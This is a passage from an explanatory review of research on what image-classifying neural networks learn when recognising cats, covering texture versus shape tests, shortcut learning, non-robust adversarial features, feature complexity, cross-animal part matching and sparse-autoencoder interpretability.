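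ResNet-50 did fairly well with tiles 75 pixels across and badly with tiles 37 pixels across, so it seems to need contours that fit into the larger tiles but not the smaller ones. In a close-up of a cat, that could be an ear or an eye with its surroundings. A ResNet-50 that the researchers trained on ImageNet also reached 74.2% accuracy, 13 points more than BagNet with its 33-pixel patches, so it probably uses some evidence from larger areas than BagNet can.

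The dependence on local shape isn't built into convolutional networks. Better training raised ResNet-50's figure for the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62% without any change to its design. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, did about as well as the standard vision transformer. But newer training didn't help every network, and EfficientNet did slightly worse than the old ResNet-50. Some modern training also hides parts of the image, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may give networks practice with broken-up pictures. If so, better scores wouldn't mean that the networks use local shape less.

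### How strong is the case against texture bias?

The study's main weakness is that its alterations are not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The comparison between 80% and 28% for ResNet-50 therefore sets a mild loss of texture against a drastic loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two cues at once, and networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. This supports their ranking, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be if the alterations were equally severe.

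The comparison with people is safer because people and networks saw the same altered photographs. People lost 2% of their accuracy when the texture was smoothed, and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. By this measure, the network relied on texture more than people do, although the paper's title denies a texture bias. The network also relied on local shape more than people do.

Whiskers are also hard to classify as either texture or shape. They are so thin that a filter designed to remove fine detail would probably blur most of them away. A network that relied heavily on whiskers might therefore appear in these results to rely on texture, although people would say it had found a part of the animal.

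The test also shows how much a network's reliance on a cue depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial photographs, smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance, while networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Texture is the sensible cue for sorting fields and residential areas, which have distinctive textures and no fixed outline.

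### Why the two tests disagree

The same network can favor texture in one test and rely on shape in the other. Suppose a network adds 3 points for a class when the right local shapes are present and 2 points when the right texture covers the object. It picks the class with the most points, as long as that total is more than 2.5.

In a hypothetical example, a network gives an ordinary photograph of a cat 5 points for *cat*. Smoothing the fur lowers the score to 3, and the network still answers "cat". Shuffling small tiles of the photograph instead lowers it to 2, and the network fails. Burgert and colleagues would say that the network relies on local shape. In a cue-conflict test, elephant skin fills both the cat's outline and the background. If twice the area gives twice the points, *elephant* gets 4 points and *cat* gets 3, so the same network prefers texture. If the skin covers only the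 cat, *elephant* gets 2 points and the network answers "cat" again.

Real networks react to the background in much the same way. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on versions of the cue-conflict pictures with the texture removed from the background, and the networks' shape bias rose consistently. For ordinary networks, it rose about as much as it did after retraining on pictures with altered textures. Some of the original preference for texture must therefore come from how much of the picture the texture covers.

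Part of the disagreement is also about what "texture" means. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." The creases in an elephant's skin are short curved lines, so a network that detects them could be described as using either texture or very local shape. The shuffled tiles suggest that the network needs something larger than a crease, and this is what matters for whether it recognises parts. ResNet-50 did fail on the elephant-skin cat, but that is weak evidence that it has learned nothing about cats except their fur.

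### The same pieces in a different order

None of these tests directly measures how well a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. Shuffling a photograph damages contours at every cut, and a high shape bias may come from local shapes alone. Doshi and colleagues avoid both problems with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another.

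They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. At each step, the program calculates a correction that would make the picture look more like a wolf. It also rearranges the pieces of the picture, calculates a correction that would make the result look more like an elephant, and puts the pieces of that correction back in their original order. It then applies both corrections. After many steps, the picture is a plausible wolf that becomes a plausible elephant when its pieces are rearranged.

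The test has 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine kinds of animal, including cats. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly, so guessing gives (1/9)², or 1.2%. A network that relied on the pieces alone would give both pictures the same label, so it would get no credit for the pair.

| Network | Training | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Class labels | 5.5% |
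| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-supervised | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 77.8% |

The best models came close to the level of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. The pieces meet along different edges in the two pictures, so a network might have recognised the animals from small details at the joins. BagNet is good at small details but got almost nothing right, which is evidence against this explanation.

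ViT-B/16 and SigLIP are both vision transformers with 16-pixel patches, and they have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.4% and 75.0%. But SigLIP got 56 of the 72 pairs right and ViT-B/16 got 17. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the transformer design explains the difference, which leaves the training. SigLIP and DINOv2 were trained with different methods from ViT-B/16 and on much larger and more varied collections of pictures, so these scores can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

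The scores also depend on things other than arrangement. All the pictures are computer-generated paintings in black on grey, and a network trained only on photographs may have trouble with the style. Requiring both answers to be correct also makes the differences look larger. If ResNet-50's errors on the two pictures were independent, its score of 16.7% would mean it classified about 41% of individual pictures correctly, well above the 11% expected from guessing.

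Doshi and colleagues therefore also restricted which patches could exchange information in two of the vision transformers. DINOv2's anagram score dropped sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches farther away. ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. These results make it much less likely that DINOv2 did well just because it had paintings in its training data.

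They also compared how similar the networks' activations were for different pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. In its last layers, the two wolves were more similar, and sharing pieces no longer made two pictures more alike. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout. A network with an excellent ear detector but no sensitivity to arrangement would produce a pattern like ResNet-50's.

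### Newer models and language

Models that learn from both images and text do well on all these tests. CLIP's vision transformer kept 75.8% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 76.3% for people. No other network in Burgert and colleagues' comparison was closer to people on either kind of shape. The models trained with text also had the highest anagram scores in the table above. These figures are for the part of a model that processes images, and a chatbot built on it may use the information differently.

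Training with language can also change which cue a network follows in the cue-conflict test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses small images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Standard networks mostly followed the texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. The paper suggests that language guidance leads to more abstract and global representations.

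That may be true, but a higher shape bias isn't good evidence for it. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods known to increase shape bias: training on pictures with altered textures, training on adversarial examples, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram scores. Across all 86 models, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A model can increase its shape bias by relying more on the curve of an ear, without relying more on where the ear is.

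### An ear and its place on the head

A network may recognise a cat by its parts without using their arrangement. A 3 × 3 shuffle can leave a cat's ear intact but move it to the bottom of the picture, and ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy on photographs shuffled this way. It could use the ear's pointed contour as evidence for *cat* wherever the ear was. A network that uses the arrangement has to respond more strongly when the ears are above the eyes and the whiskers are on either side of the nose than when the same parts are jumbled.

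DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are sensitive to how the pieces of an image are arranged, but the anagrams don't show whether they represent parts such as ears and tails. The pieces are arbitrary squares. Two squares may each hold half an ear, and a line that forms part of a cat's back in one picture may form part of a turtle's shell in the other. A model could therefore recognise both animals from the overall figure that the squares form, without representing any part separately. Doshi and colleagues accept that their test doesn't directly measure whether a model builds objects out of parts. A test of that would have to move whole parts and leave everything else unchanged, for example by showing a cat with its ears on its cheeks and its tail growing from its forehead.

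## Training experiments on which features are learned

Testing a trained network on altered photographs shows what it responds to, but not why training produced that response. Ordinary training photographs contain fur, ears, whiskers and backgrounds together, and nobody controls how well each predicts the label. Researchers can learn more about the cause by building or modifying the training data.

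### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The earlier example of whiskers and fur compared the cues only by predictivity, as if both were equally easy to extract.

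To vary the two properties separately, the researchers used invented data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one label and −μ for the other. Its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label, so a μ of 1.28 gives 90% and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The network receives a list of 100 values instead of the two numbers:

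x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are fixed random patterns, and each α sets how strongly a feature appears in the input. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut more prominent but no more predictive of the label. An ideal classifier would correct for the scaling, so any extra reliance on the amplified feature is a bias of the network.

When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example at 85% against 90%. Deeper networks were more biased, while networks without rectification or a similar nonlinear step showed little bias.

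Hermann and colleagues also analysed a very wide network with one hidden layer and rectification. With some simplifying approximations, they found that it is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. It is therefore more sensitive to an 85% shortcut than to a 90% core feature if the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 (1.28/1.04) times the core feature's. In the earlier example, whiskers alone gave 65% accuracy and fur 95%, so whiskers would need over four times the amplification of fur for the network to be more sensitive to them. In real photographs, whiskers are the fainter cue.

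The researchers then represented the two features as a circle and a square, with the information in their colours, and varied their sizes. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when it was less predictive. This could help explain why networks rely on fur, which covers most of a cat.

Photographs gave a similar result. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell water birds from land birds. The bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how reliably the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Making the bird larger and removing patches or colour from the background all helped.

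The two properties are harder to separate when researchers have to estimate availability from a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises as its correlation with the correct label rises. The invented data avoid this problem because the researchers set the amplification by hand.

### A cue the size of one pixel

A network can learn a feature even if it is small. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the category, with slight variation between images. Airplanes, for example, had it in one place and horses in another. In other versions, they covered the photographs with noise whose statistics depended on the category.

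They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-101 on these pictures. When the test pictures had the right pixel for their category, accuracy was nearly perfect. When the pixel came from another category, the networks named that category instead, so accuracy was at or below chance. With no added pixel, VGG-16 was close to chance and ResNet-101 did somewhat better. The networks had learned little about the airplanes and horses themselves, or at least used little of what they had learned.

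The pixel identified the category almost perfectly, while VGG-16 reached only about 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The experiment therefore shows that the networks have no built-in preference for shape strong enough to override a better predictor. Malhotra and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that convolutional networks are unable to learn shape.

They also tried to encourage networks to use shape. In one experiment, only three of the ten categories had the pixel, so the network had to learn to recognise the other seven from the photographs themselves. It did so with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied completely on the pixel for the other three. In another experiment, VGG-16 first learned all ten categories from unaltered photographs and then continued training on pictures with the pixel. Its accuracy on pictures without the pixel fell from about 90% to near chance.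 Researchers call this loss of a learned ability catastrophic forgetting.

The pixel interfered with learning even when some training pictures lacked it. When 90% had it, accuracy on pictures without it was about 70%, and when 70% had it, accuracy was still below normal. This may be because a picture adds almost nothing to the cross-entropy loss once the network uses the pixel to classify it confidently and correctly. That picture then hardly changes the weights, so only the pictures without the pixel still train the network to use shape.

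Whiskers are also small, but they lack the pixel's other advantages. They appear at different positions and angles, and many photographs of cats don't show them clearly. A network could learn whiskers if no easier feature predicted the label as well, but fur is usually easier to learn and predicts the label at least as well.

### Does the design or the data rule out configuration?

The networks in the previous section that relied little on the arrangement of parts may have been unable to learn it, or may not have needed to. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) tested these possibilities in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* by controlling the size and arrangement of features separately.

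The researchers first trained a base network whose receptive field was limited to 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels across. They then froze it and trained a second network on its output maps. The second network could combine information from the whole image, so it could learn how the local features were arranged. In another version, they shuffled the positions of the base network's outputs, in the same way for every image, before passing them to the second network. Unlike shuffling pieces of a photograph, this changes the arrangement without cutting through any contours.

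The researchers used human-drawn sketches of 125 kinds of object, photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and ImageNet. For sketches, adding the second network to a base network with a small receptive field greatly improved accuracy, though the improvement was smaller when the positions were shuffled. For the animal photographs and ImageNet, the second network helped much less, and shuffling removed the benefit. A version that processed each position separately improved accuracy only slightly, so the extra layers alone don't explain the result.

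Convolutional networks can therefore learn how parts are arranged when the training pictures require it. Sketches have no fur or other surface texture, so a network has to use lines and how they fit together. In photographs of animals, small patches often contain enough evidence to identify the animal.

The need for arrangement also varies by class. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's score after shuffling by its score before shuffling. With the 11-pixel base network, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 for ImageNet classes and from 0.61 to 0.96 for the animal collection. Zebras and brain coral, which have distinctive surfaces, were among the least affected ImageNet classes, while water towers and horse carts were among the most affected.

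Even on sketches, the networks used the arrangement of features only over limited areas. Increasing the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels, about 4% of the image, made little difference. Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks used the shape of whole objects, and they think medium-sized features are the most useful. A cat's full outline identifies it well but changes with every pose, while a short curve appears in most pictures of cats but also in pictures of other things. An ear-sized feature varies less than the outline and is more distinctive than the curve. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out that convolution, which works from small areas outwards, adds to the preference.

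Some of these medium-sized features resemble parts of objects. The researchers repeatedly cropped each sketch until the network no longer classified it correctly, then grouped the smallest crops that the network had still classified correctly. For horses, the groups included hair, side views of the head, and legs.

### Adversarial examples and relabelled photographs

Ordinary photographs, with no planted pixels, may also contain predictive patterns that people don't notice. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with imperceptible alterations that change a network's answer. To make one, a program starts with a photograph x and a wrong class t, such as *cat* for a picture of a dog. It then searches within a small distance ε of x for an image x′ that minimises the network's error for the label t.

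As described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if its correlation with the label, the average of y · f(x), is positive. A feature is also *robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after the worst alteration δ from an allowed set:

average of [ the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.9 with the correct label. If the allowed alterations to an image can shift the first feature's value by at most 0.2 in either direction, its worst-case correlation is 0.7, so it is robustly useful. If they can shift the second feature's value by 1.5, its worst-case correlation is −0.6. Ilyas and colleagues call the second feature useful but *non-robust*, because it helps with ordinary photographs but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

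To find out whether photographs contain such features, the researchers built training sets that appear mislabelled. For one set, a program picked a random class for each photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A photograph of a dog might be labelled *cat*, for example, although people still see a dog. The researchers then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

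The new network classified ordinary photographs well, though it should have done no better than guessing if the alterations were meaningless. The visible objects had almost no relation to the labels, so the network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also applied to real cats. Ilyas and colleagues also tried a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog *cat*. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call ordinary dogs cats, but the network trained on these images also worked on ordinary photographs.

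They also used another method to separate the two kinds of feature. A program started with an unrelated picture and changed its pixels until the activations just before a network's final layer matched those for a target photograph. The new picture got the target's label. When the activations came from a standard network, the result still looked mostly like the unrelated picture. A new network trained on such pictures reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to the original study's figures as quoted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). When the activations came from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, the figure was 85.4%, and the new network also resisted many attacks. Networks with different designs gave the same results, so the pictures weren't just storing the first network's weights.

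These experiments show that some features people can't see are real regularities in the data, but they don't show that every adversarial example uses such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. Goh objects that a feature could meet the definition of useful and non-robust by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such mixtures wouldn't have worked on ordinary photographs.

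Li and colleagues accept that non-robust features help with labelling but doubt that they are generally useful. They used the robust and non-robust pictures for three kinds of self-supervised training: making two views of a picture agree, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on the resulting features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

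Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. Their results support this, especially since both sets of pictures came from supervised classifiers. The results also weaken the idea that a network has found something about cats as fundamental as their anatomy. They don't show that the patterns are illusory, because a pattern can predict labels in new photographs and still be of little use for filling in a hidden patch.

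### A whisker thinner than a pixel

Some features that people see easily in life barely survive in a photograph. Suppose a cat's face is 100 mm wide and covers 100 pixels. Each pixel then covers 1 mm, and a whisker 0.3 mm thick covers about a third of a pixel's width. If the whisker has a brightness of 250 and the fur behind it 100, a pixel that contains both records roughly

0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 100 = 145

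The contrast has fallen from 150 to 45. A filter can still detect the whisker by adding up the difference along its length, so a long faint line is easier to find than a faint dot. But if the picture shows the whole cat, with 500 mm across 224 pixels, the contrast drops to about 20, and at CIFAR-10's 32 pixels to about 3. Enlarging the picture afterwards, as Malhotra and colleagues did, doesn't restore the detail.

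Many training experiments use CIFAR-10 because its pictures are small and training is quick. These experiments can't show whether a network would learn whiskers, since whiskers are barely visible in such small pictures. Even at normal resolution, the absence of a whisker detector may be due more to the photographs than to how the network recognizes cats.

A whisker with a contrast of 3 is also easy to erase or add without anyone noticing. It could therefore be a non-robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, even though whiskers are a part that people name. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. If this hypothesis is right, some of what looks like noise to people comes from ordinary parts of animals.

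### When simple and complex features appear

Networks do sometimes learn whiskers. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, extracted 10,000 features from the layer before the final one in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each feature was a pattern across many units. They measured how well a simple linear formula could recover each feature from earlier layers and defined its complexity as

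complexity = 1 − average recovery score over the layers

If the scores for four layers are 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, the complexity is about 0.08, because the feature is available almost from the start. Scores of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 give a complexity of 0.7, because the network needs most of its layers to compute the feature.

The researchers sorted the features into 150 groups and looked closely at 30 of them. The simplest included sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds. Ears were among the complex ones, and whiskers and insect legs were the most complex. Fel and colleagues point out that networks also have trouble following threadlike structures in other tasks. The names come from looking at pictures, which carries the risks described earlier, so the whisker group may also respond to other thin lines. The group is still good evidence against the claim that networks can't learn anything like a whisker.

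More complex features tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it appeared. By the end of training, complex features also mattered less to the class scores, although this pattern was absent after the first pass through the data. Researchers call a network's preference for easily computed features *simplicity bias*. But the measure of importance averages a feature's contribution over many images, so it may understate a feature that matters a lot in the few photographs where it appears.

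A feature's complexity can also change during training. As training continued, the most important features became readable in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling and suggest that the network finds shorter ways to compute the features it uses most.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar movement in a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the model's classification token at many points in training and compared the latents across layers. Latents that moved mostly went to earlier layers, by up to about 2.5 layers on average in the groups that moved most. No more than about 4% of latents moved deeper at any layer and stage of training.

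Class-specific latents became more common during training. The researchers counted a latent as class-specific if its activation for one class was more than twice its activation for any other. By this rule, 8% of latents were class-specific after the first pass (70 of 825), 27% after 100 passes (259 of 959) and 33% after 300 (461 of 1,406). Most of the increase came in the first third of training.

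Järve and colleagues didn't classify latents by part, so their counts can't show when a transformer learns ears or tails. They also examined only the classification token, which collects information about the whole picture, and only supervised training. They found the same direction of movement as was found for ResNet-50, but each study followed a single type of network.

### Changing what a network learns

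If training favours cues that are predictive and easy to compute, changing the data should change which cues networks learn. Malhotra and colleagues cite the elephant-skin study, in which networks developed a shape bias when researchers changed the training pictures to make shape the most reliable cue. The anagram tests in the previous section showed that a network can have such a bias without being sensitive to how parts are arranged. Changing the pictures makes one shortcut less useful, but the network can still learn another local cue in its place.

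Researchers can also limit the visual information a network can use. Malhotra and colleagues replaced VGG-16's first layer with fixed edge-detecting filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. The network then relied much less on the planted pixels and noise, but its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures dropped from about 95% to about 70%. Some of the loss came from removing colour, and some from blocking fine patterns that had helped with classification. The researchers acknowledge that a broader planted cue would pass through the filters.

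Another option is to change the task. *Adversarial training* makes the network minimise its error on the worst allowed alteration of each picture, so relying on a feature that such an alteration can reverse no longer helps. Farahat and colleagues suggest training on a task other than object recognition. They cite work in which artificial agents developed a shape bias after learning to communicate efficiently, and evidence that children's shape bias may develop partly through handling objects.

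The most direct way to get a whisker detector is to train for one. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a list of concepts chosen by people, such as "whiskers visible" and "pointed ears", and then calculates the label from those estimates. A common training error is

total error = label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts count. Somebody has to label them, though. Marking ten parts as present or absent in 1.3 million photographs takes 13 million judgements, or about 7,200 hours at two seconds each, and tracing outlines would take far longer.

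The list also limits what the network can distinguish. Tabbies, tiger cats and Egyptian cats have the same parts, so a model restricted to parts couldn't distinguish them unless the list also included coat pattern. The network can also label "whiskers visible" correctly without using the whiskers. If nearly every close-up of a cat shows both whiskers and fur, fur predicts the whisker label almost as well as it predicts *cat*. The training set needs cats whose whiskers are hidden or missing, or the network can learn to rely on fur for the whisker label, just as it can for *cat*.

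## Looking for parts in patterns spread over many units

A concept bottleneck model has an output for whiskers because researchers put one there. An ordinary network may hold the same information in a pattern of activity across many units, so counting single-unit detectors would miss it. But patterns are harder to search than units, because a layer has a fixed number of units but endlessly many possible patterns, and some of them will seem meaningful by chance.

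### A tail direction without a tail unit

The first section imagined a network with one unit for strips of fur, one for curved outlines and one for thin things against a plain background. If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are their activations at some position in a photograph, a weighted sum can pick out tails:

tail reading = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

Suppose every weight is 1. A cat's tail activates all three units at strength 1, giving a reading of 3. A rope activates the units for curves and thin things, giving 2, and a fur rug activates only the fur unit, giving 1. A threshold of 2.5 separates the tail from the rope and the rug, which no single unit can do.

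If each unit is an axis of a space, the weights define a *direction* in that space, and the reading measures how far the activity extends along it. The next layer computes weighted sums of the units, so a network can use a direction as easily as a single unit.

A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly with one another. If the directions for tails and wheels each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1, a wheel of strength 5 adds 0.5 to the tail reading. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

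The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks store features in this way, as sums of many nearly perpendicular directions that each match something people can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a network's activity may break down neatly into a few nearly perpendicular directions even if none of them means anything to a person.

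In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced an early method for finding a direction, which they called a *concept activation vector*. A researcher looking for tails collects photographs with and without tails, records a layer's activations for both sets, and fits a linear classifier that separates them. The classifier's weights give the tail direction. She can then test whether moving a photograph's activations slightly in that direction raises the score for *cat*.

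The weakness is that her examples define the concept. If most of the photographs with tails show cats outdoors and those without tails show cats on sofas, the direction may partly represent grass. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) class these vectors among methods with predefined concept directions, and such methods can't find a feature that nobody thought to look for.

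### Matching parts across animals

Self-supervised networks allow a test that doesn't require choosing a direction first. DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers of this kind. A researcher marks a point on one animal, such as a paw, and takes the network's list of numbers for that patch. She then finds the patch in a photograph of another animal whose list is most similar, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists f and g:

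similarity = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …) / (length of f × length of g)

If the most similar patch is on the other animal's paw, the network represents the two paws similarly despite their differences in size, fur and pose.

*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) built a test of this kind from 4,000 photographs in 100 categories, 40 of them animals. A match counts as correct if it falls within a certain distance of the correct point. That distance is a tenth of the longer side of the box around the object, or 20 pixels for a cat 200 pixels long. In the easiest task, any wheel is a correct match for a wheel. A harder task also requires the same position, so a front left wheel must be matched to a front left wheel. The hardest task also changes the category, for example from a car to a bus. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

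| Network | Same kind of part | Same position too | Same position, different category | Animals only, same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 43.8 | 30.6 | 23.9 | 31.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 66.3 |
| DINOv3 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 56.6 |
| CLIP | 25.2 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| MAE | 14.4 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

DINOv2 usually finds the right kind of part but often picks the wrong copy of it. When Dünkel and colleagues limited the choice to copies of the same part, DINOv2 chose correctly 71.9% of the time and DINOv3 76.0%. Guessing would be right 41.2% of the time. The problem is worst for furniture, with its identical legs, and smaller for animals. The tolerance may also inflate the animal scores, since a small cat's eyes can be so close together that a match to the wrong eye still counts. *When Position Favors the Wrong Part* (2026) tests left-right mistakes separately, and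 its materials include 3,879 pairs of cropped animal images.

Training without labels doesn't guarantee good part matching. MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, does even worse than CLIP. CLIP scores low even though a CLIP model kept nearly as much accuracy as people did on shuffled photographs. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the poor spatial precision of CLIP's patches to its training, which matches whole pictures with whole captions. Labelling and part matching are separate abilities. Across 37 models, the matching score predicted performance on tasks such as segmentation and tracking better than ImageNet accuracy did.

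The scores for different categories mix animals with vehicles and furniture. AP-10K contains only animals, with 10,015 photographs of 54 species from 23 families. Researchers use it to test matching within a species, between species and between families (*ImCorr*, 2026). *MARCO* (2026) trains a matcher on top of DINOv2 and reports its largest improvement over earlier methods, 4.9 percentage points, when matching between families. Some of that ability comes from the extra training on labelled points. *Geometry Matters* (2026) adds information about three-dimensional shape, which raised scores by 10.8 points for buses and 6.9 for cars but did not raise them for animals.

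The best network depends on the test. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 58.7% for DINOv3 on an older set of photographs, 2.6 points above DINOv2, but Dünkel and colleagues found DINOv2 ahead on another test.

Models that answer questions about images did worse than DINOv2 at matching parts between photographs. Dünkel and colleagues marked four points on one photograph and asked which of them corresponded to a point marked on another. DINOv2 scored 81.0%, and guessing gives 25%. The best question-answering model they tried scored 34.2% when given the marked photograph and 54.0% when given a written description of the part instead. The question-answering models included fairly small ones, such as one with 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

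The DINO results are good evidence that a network can represent corresponding parts of different animals similarly without having labels for those parts. But they don't isolate a tail feature, because the match depends on a patch's whole list of numbers, which may also reflect fur, lighting, species and the patch's position in the picture.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these ingredients by rebuilding a list of activations h from its dictionary of latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe several versions, and the simplest has two steps:

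encoder: z = max(0, Wₑ(h − b))

decoder: ĥ = W_d z + b

The matrix Wₑ turns the activations into a longer list z, with one entry for each latent. Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts given by z. The list b is a learned starting point. Training adjusts Wₑ, W_d and b to reduce

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises activity in the latents, so that most of them stay at zero.

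The penalty can favour a single tail latent over separate latents for fur and curves. Suppose a network has one unit for fur and one for curves, and a tail produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). Suppose also that b is zero and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for fur, (0, 1) for curves and (0.6, 0.8) for tails. The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly with 1.2 of fur and 1.6 of curves, or with 2 of the tail direction. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the fur and curve latents together and 0.20 for the tail latent.

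Training therefore favors giving tails their own latent if they appear often enough. But the loss doesn't refer to tails, and anything else that often combines fur and curves in the same proportions would have the same effect. Other versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

Klotz and colleagues list three known ways latents fail to match concepts. A concept can split, so that one latent responds to striped tails and another to black ones. A general tail latent can have gaps. For example, it may not respond to fox tails because a separate latent covers them. Two things that usually appear together, such as a tail and the grass behind it, can also merge into a single latent.

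### Matching latents to the attributes of birds

Researchers often name a latent after looking at the images that activate it most, which carries the same risk as naming a unit that way. Klotz and colleagues instead compared latents with existing human labels, using bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as a cone-shaped bill or a striped breast. They trained autoencoders on the classification tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of between 128 and 4,096 latents.

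They treat each latent as on if its activation is above zero, and score it with F1. This measure combines precision, the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, with recall, the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, the attribute might be present in images 1 to 4 of a set of eight photographs. Latent A fires on images 1 and 2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Latent B fires on images 3 and 5, and its F1 is 0.33. If either latent firing counts as a detection, the pair covers images 1, 2, 3 and 5, and its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Adding latent B improves the match, although B is a poor detector by itself.

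The matching procedure builds such groups one latent at a time. It picks the best latent, sets aside the images this latent covers, and looks for the latent that best fits the rest. It stops when adding another latent would not raise F1. If a latent C fires on images 4, 6 and 7, adding it would cover all four images with the attribute but bring the false alarms to three. F1 would fall to 0.73, so the procedure leaves C out.

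Groups of latents consistently matched the attributes better than single latents did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute in one autoencoder, half of the attributes needed five or fewer. A search for single latents would therefore miss attributes that several latents cover together.

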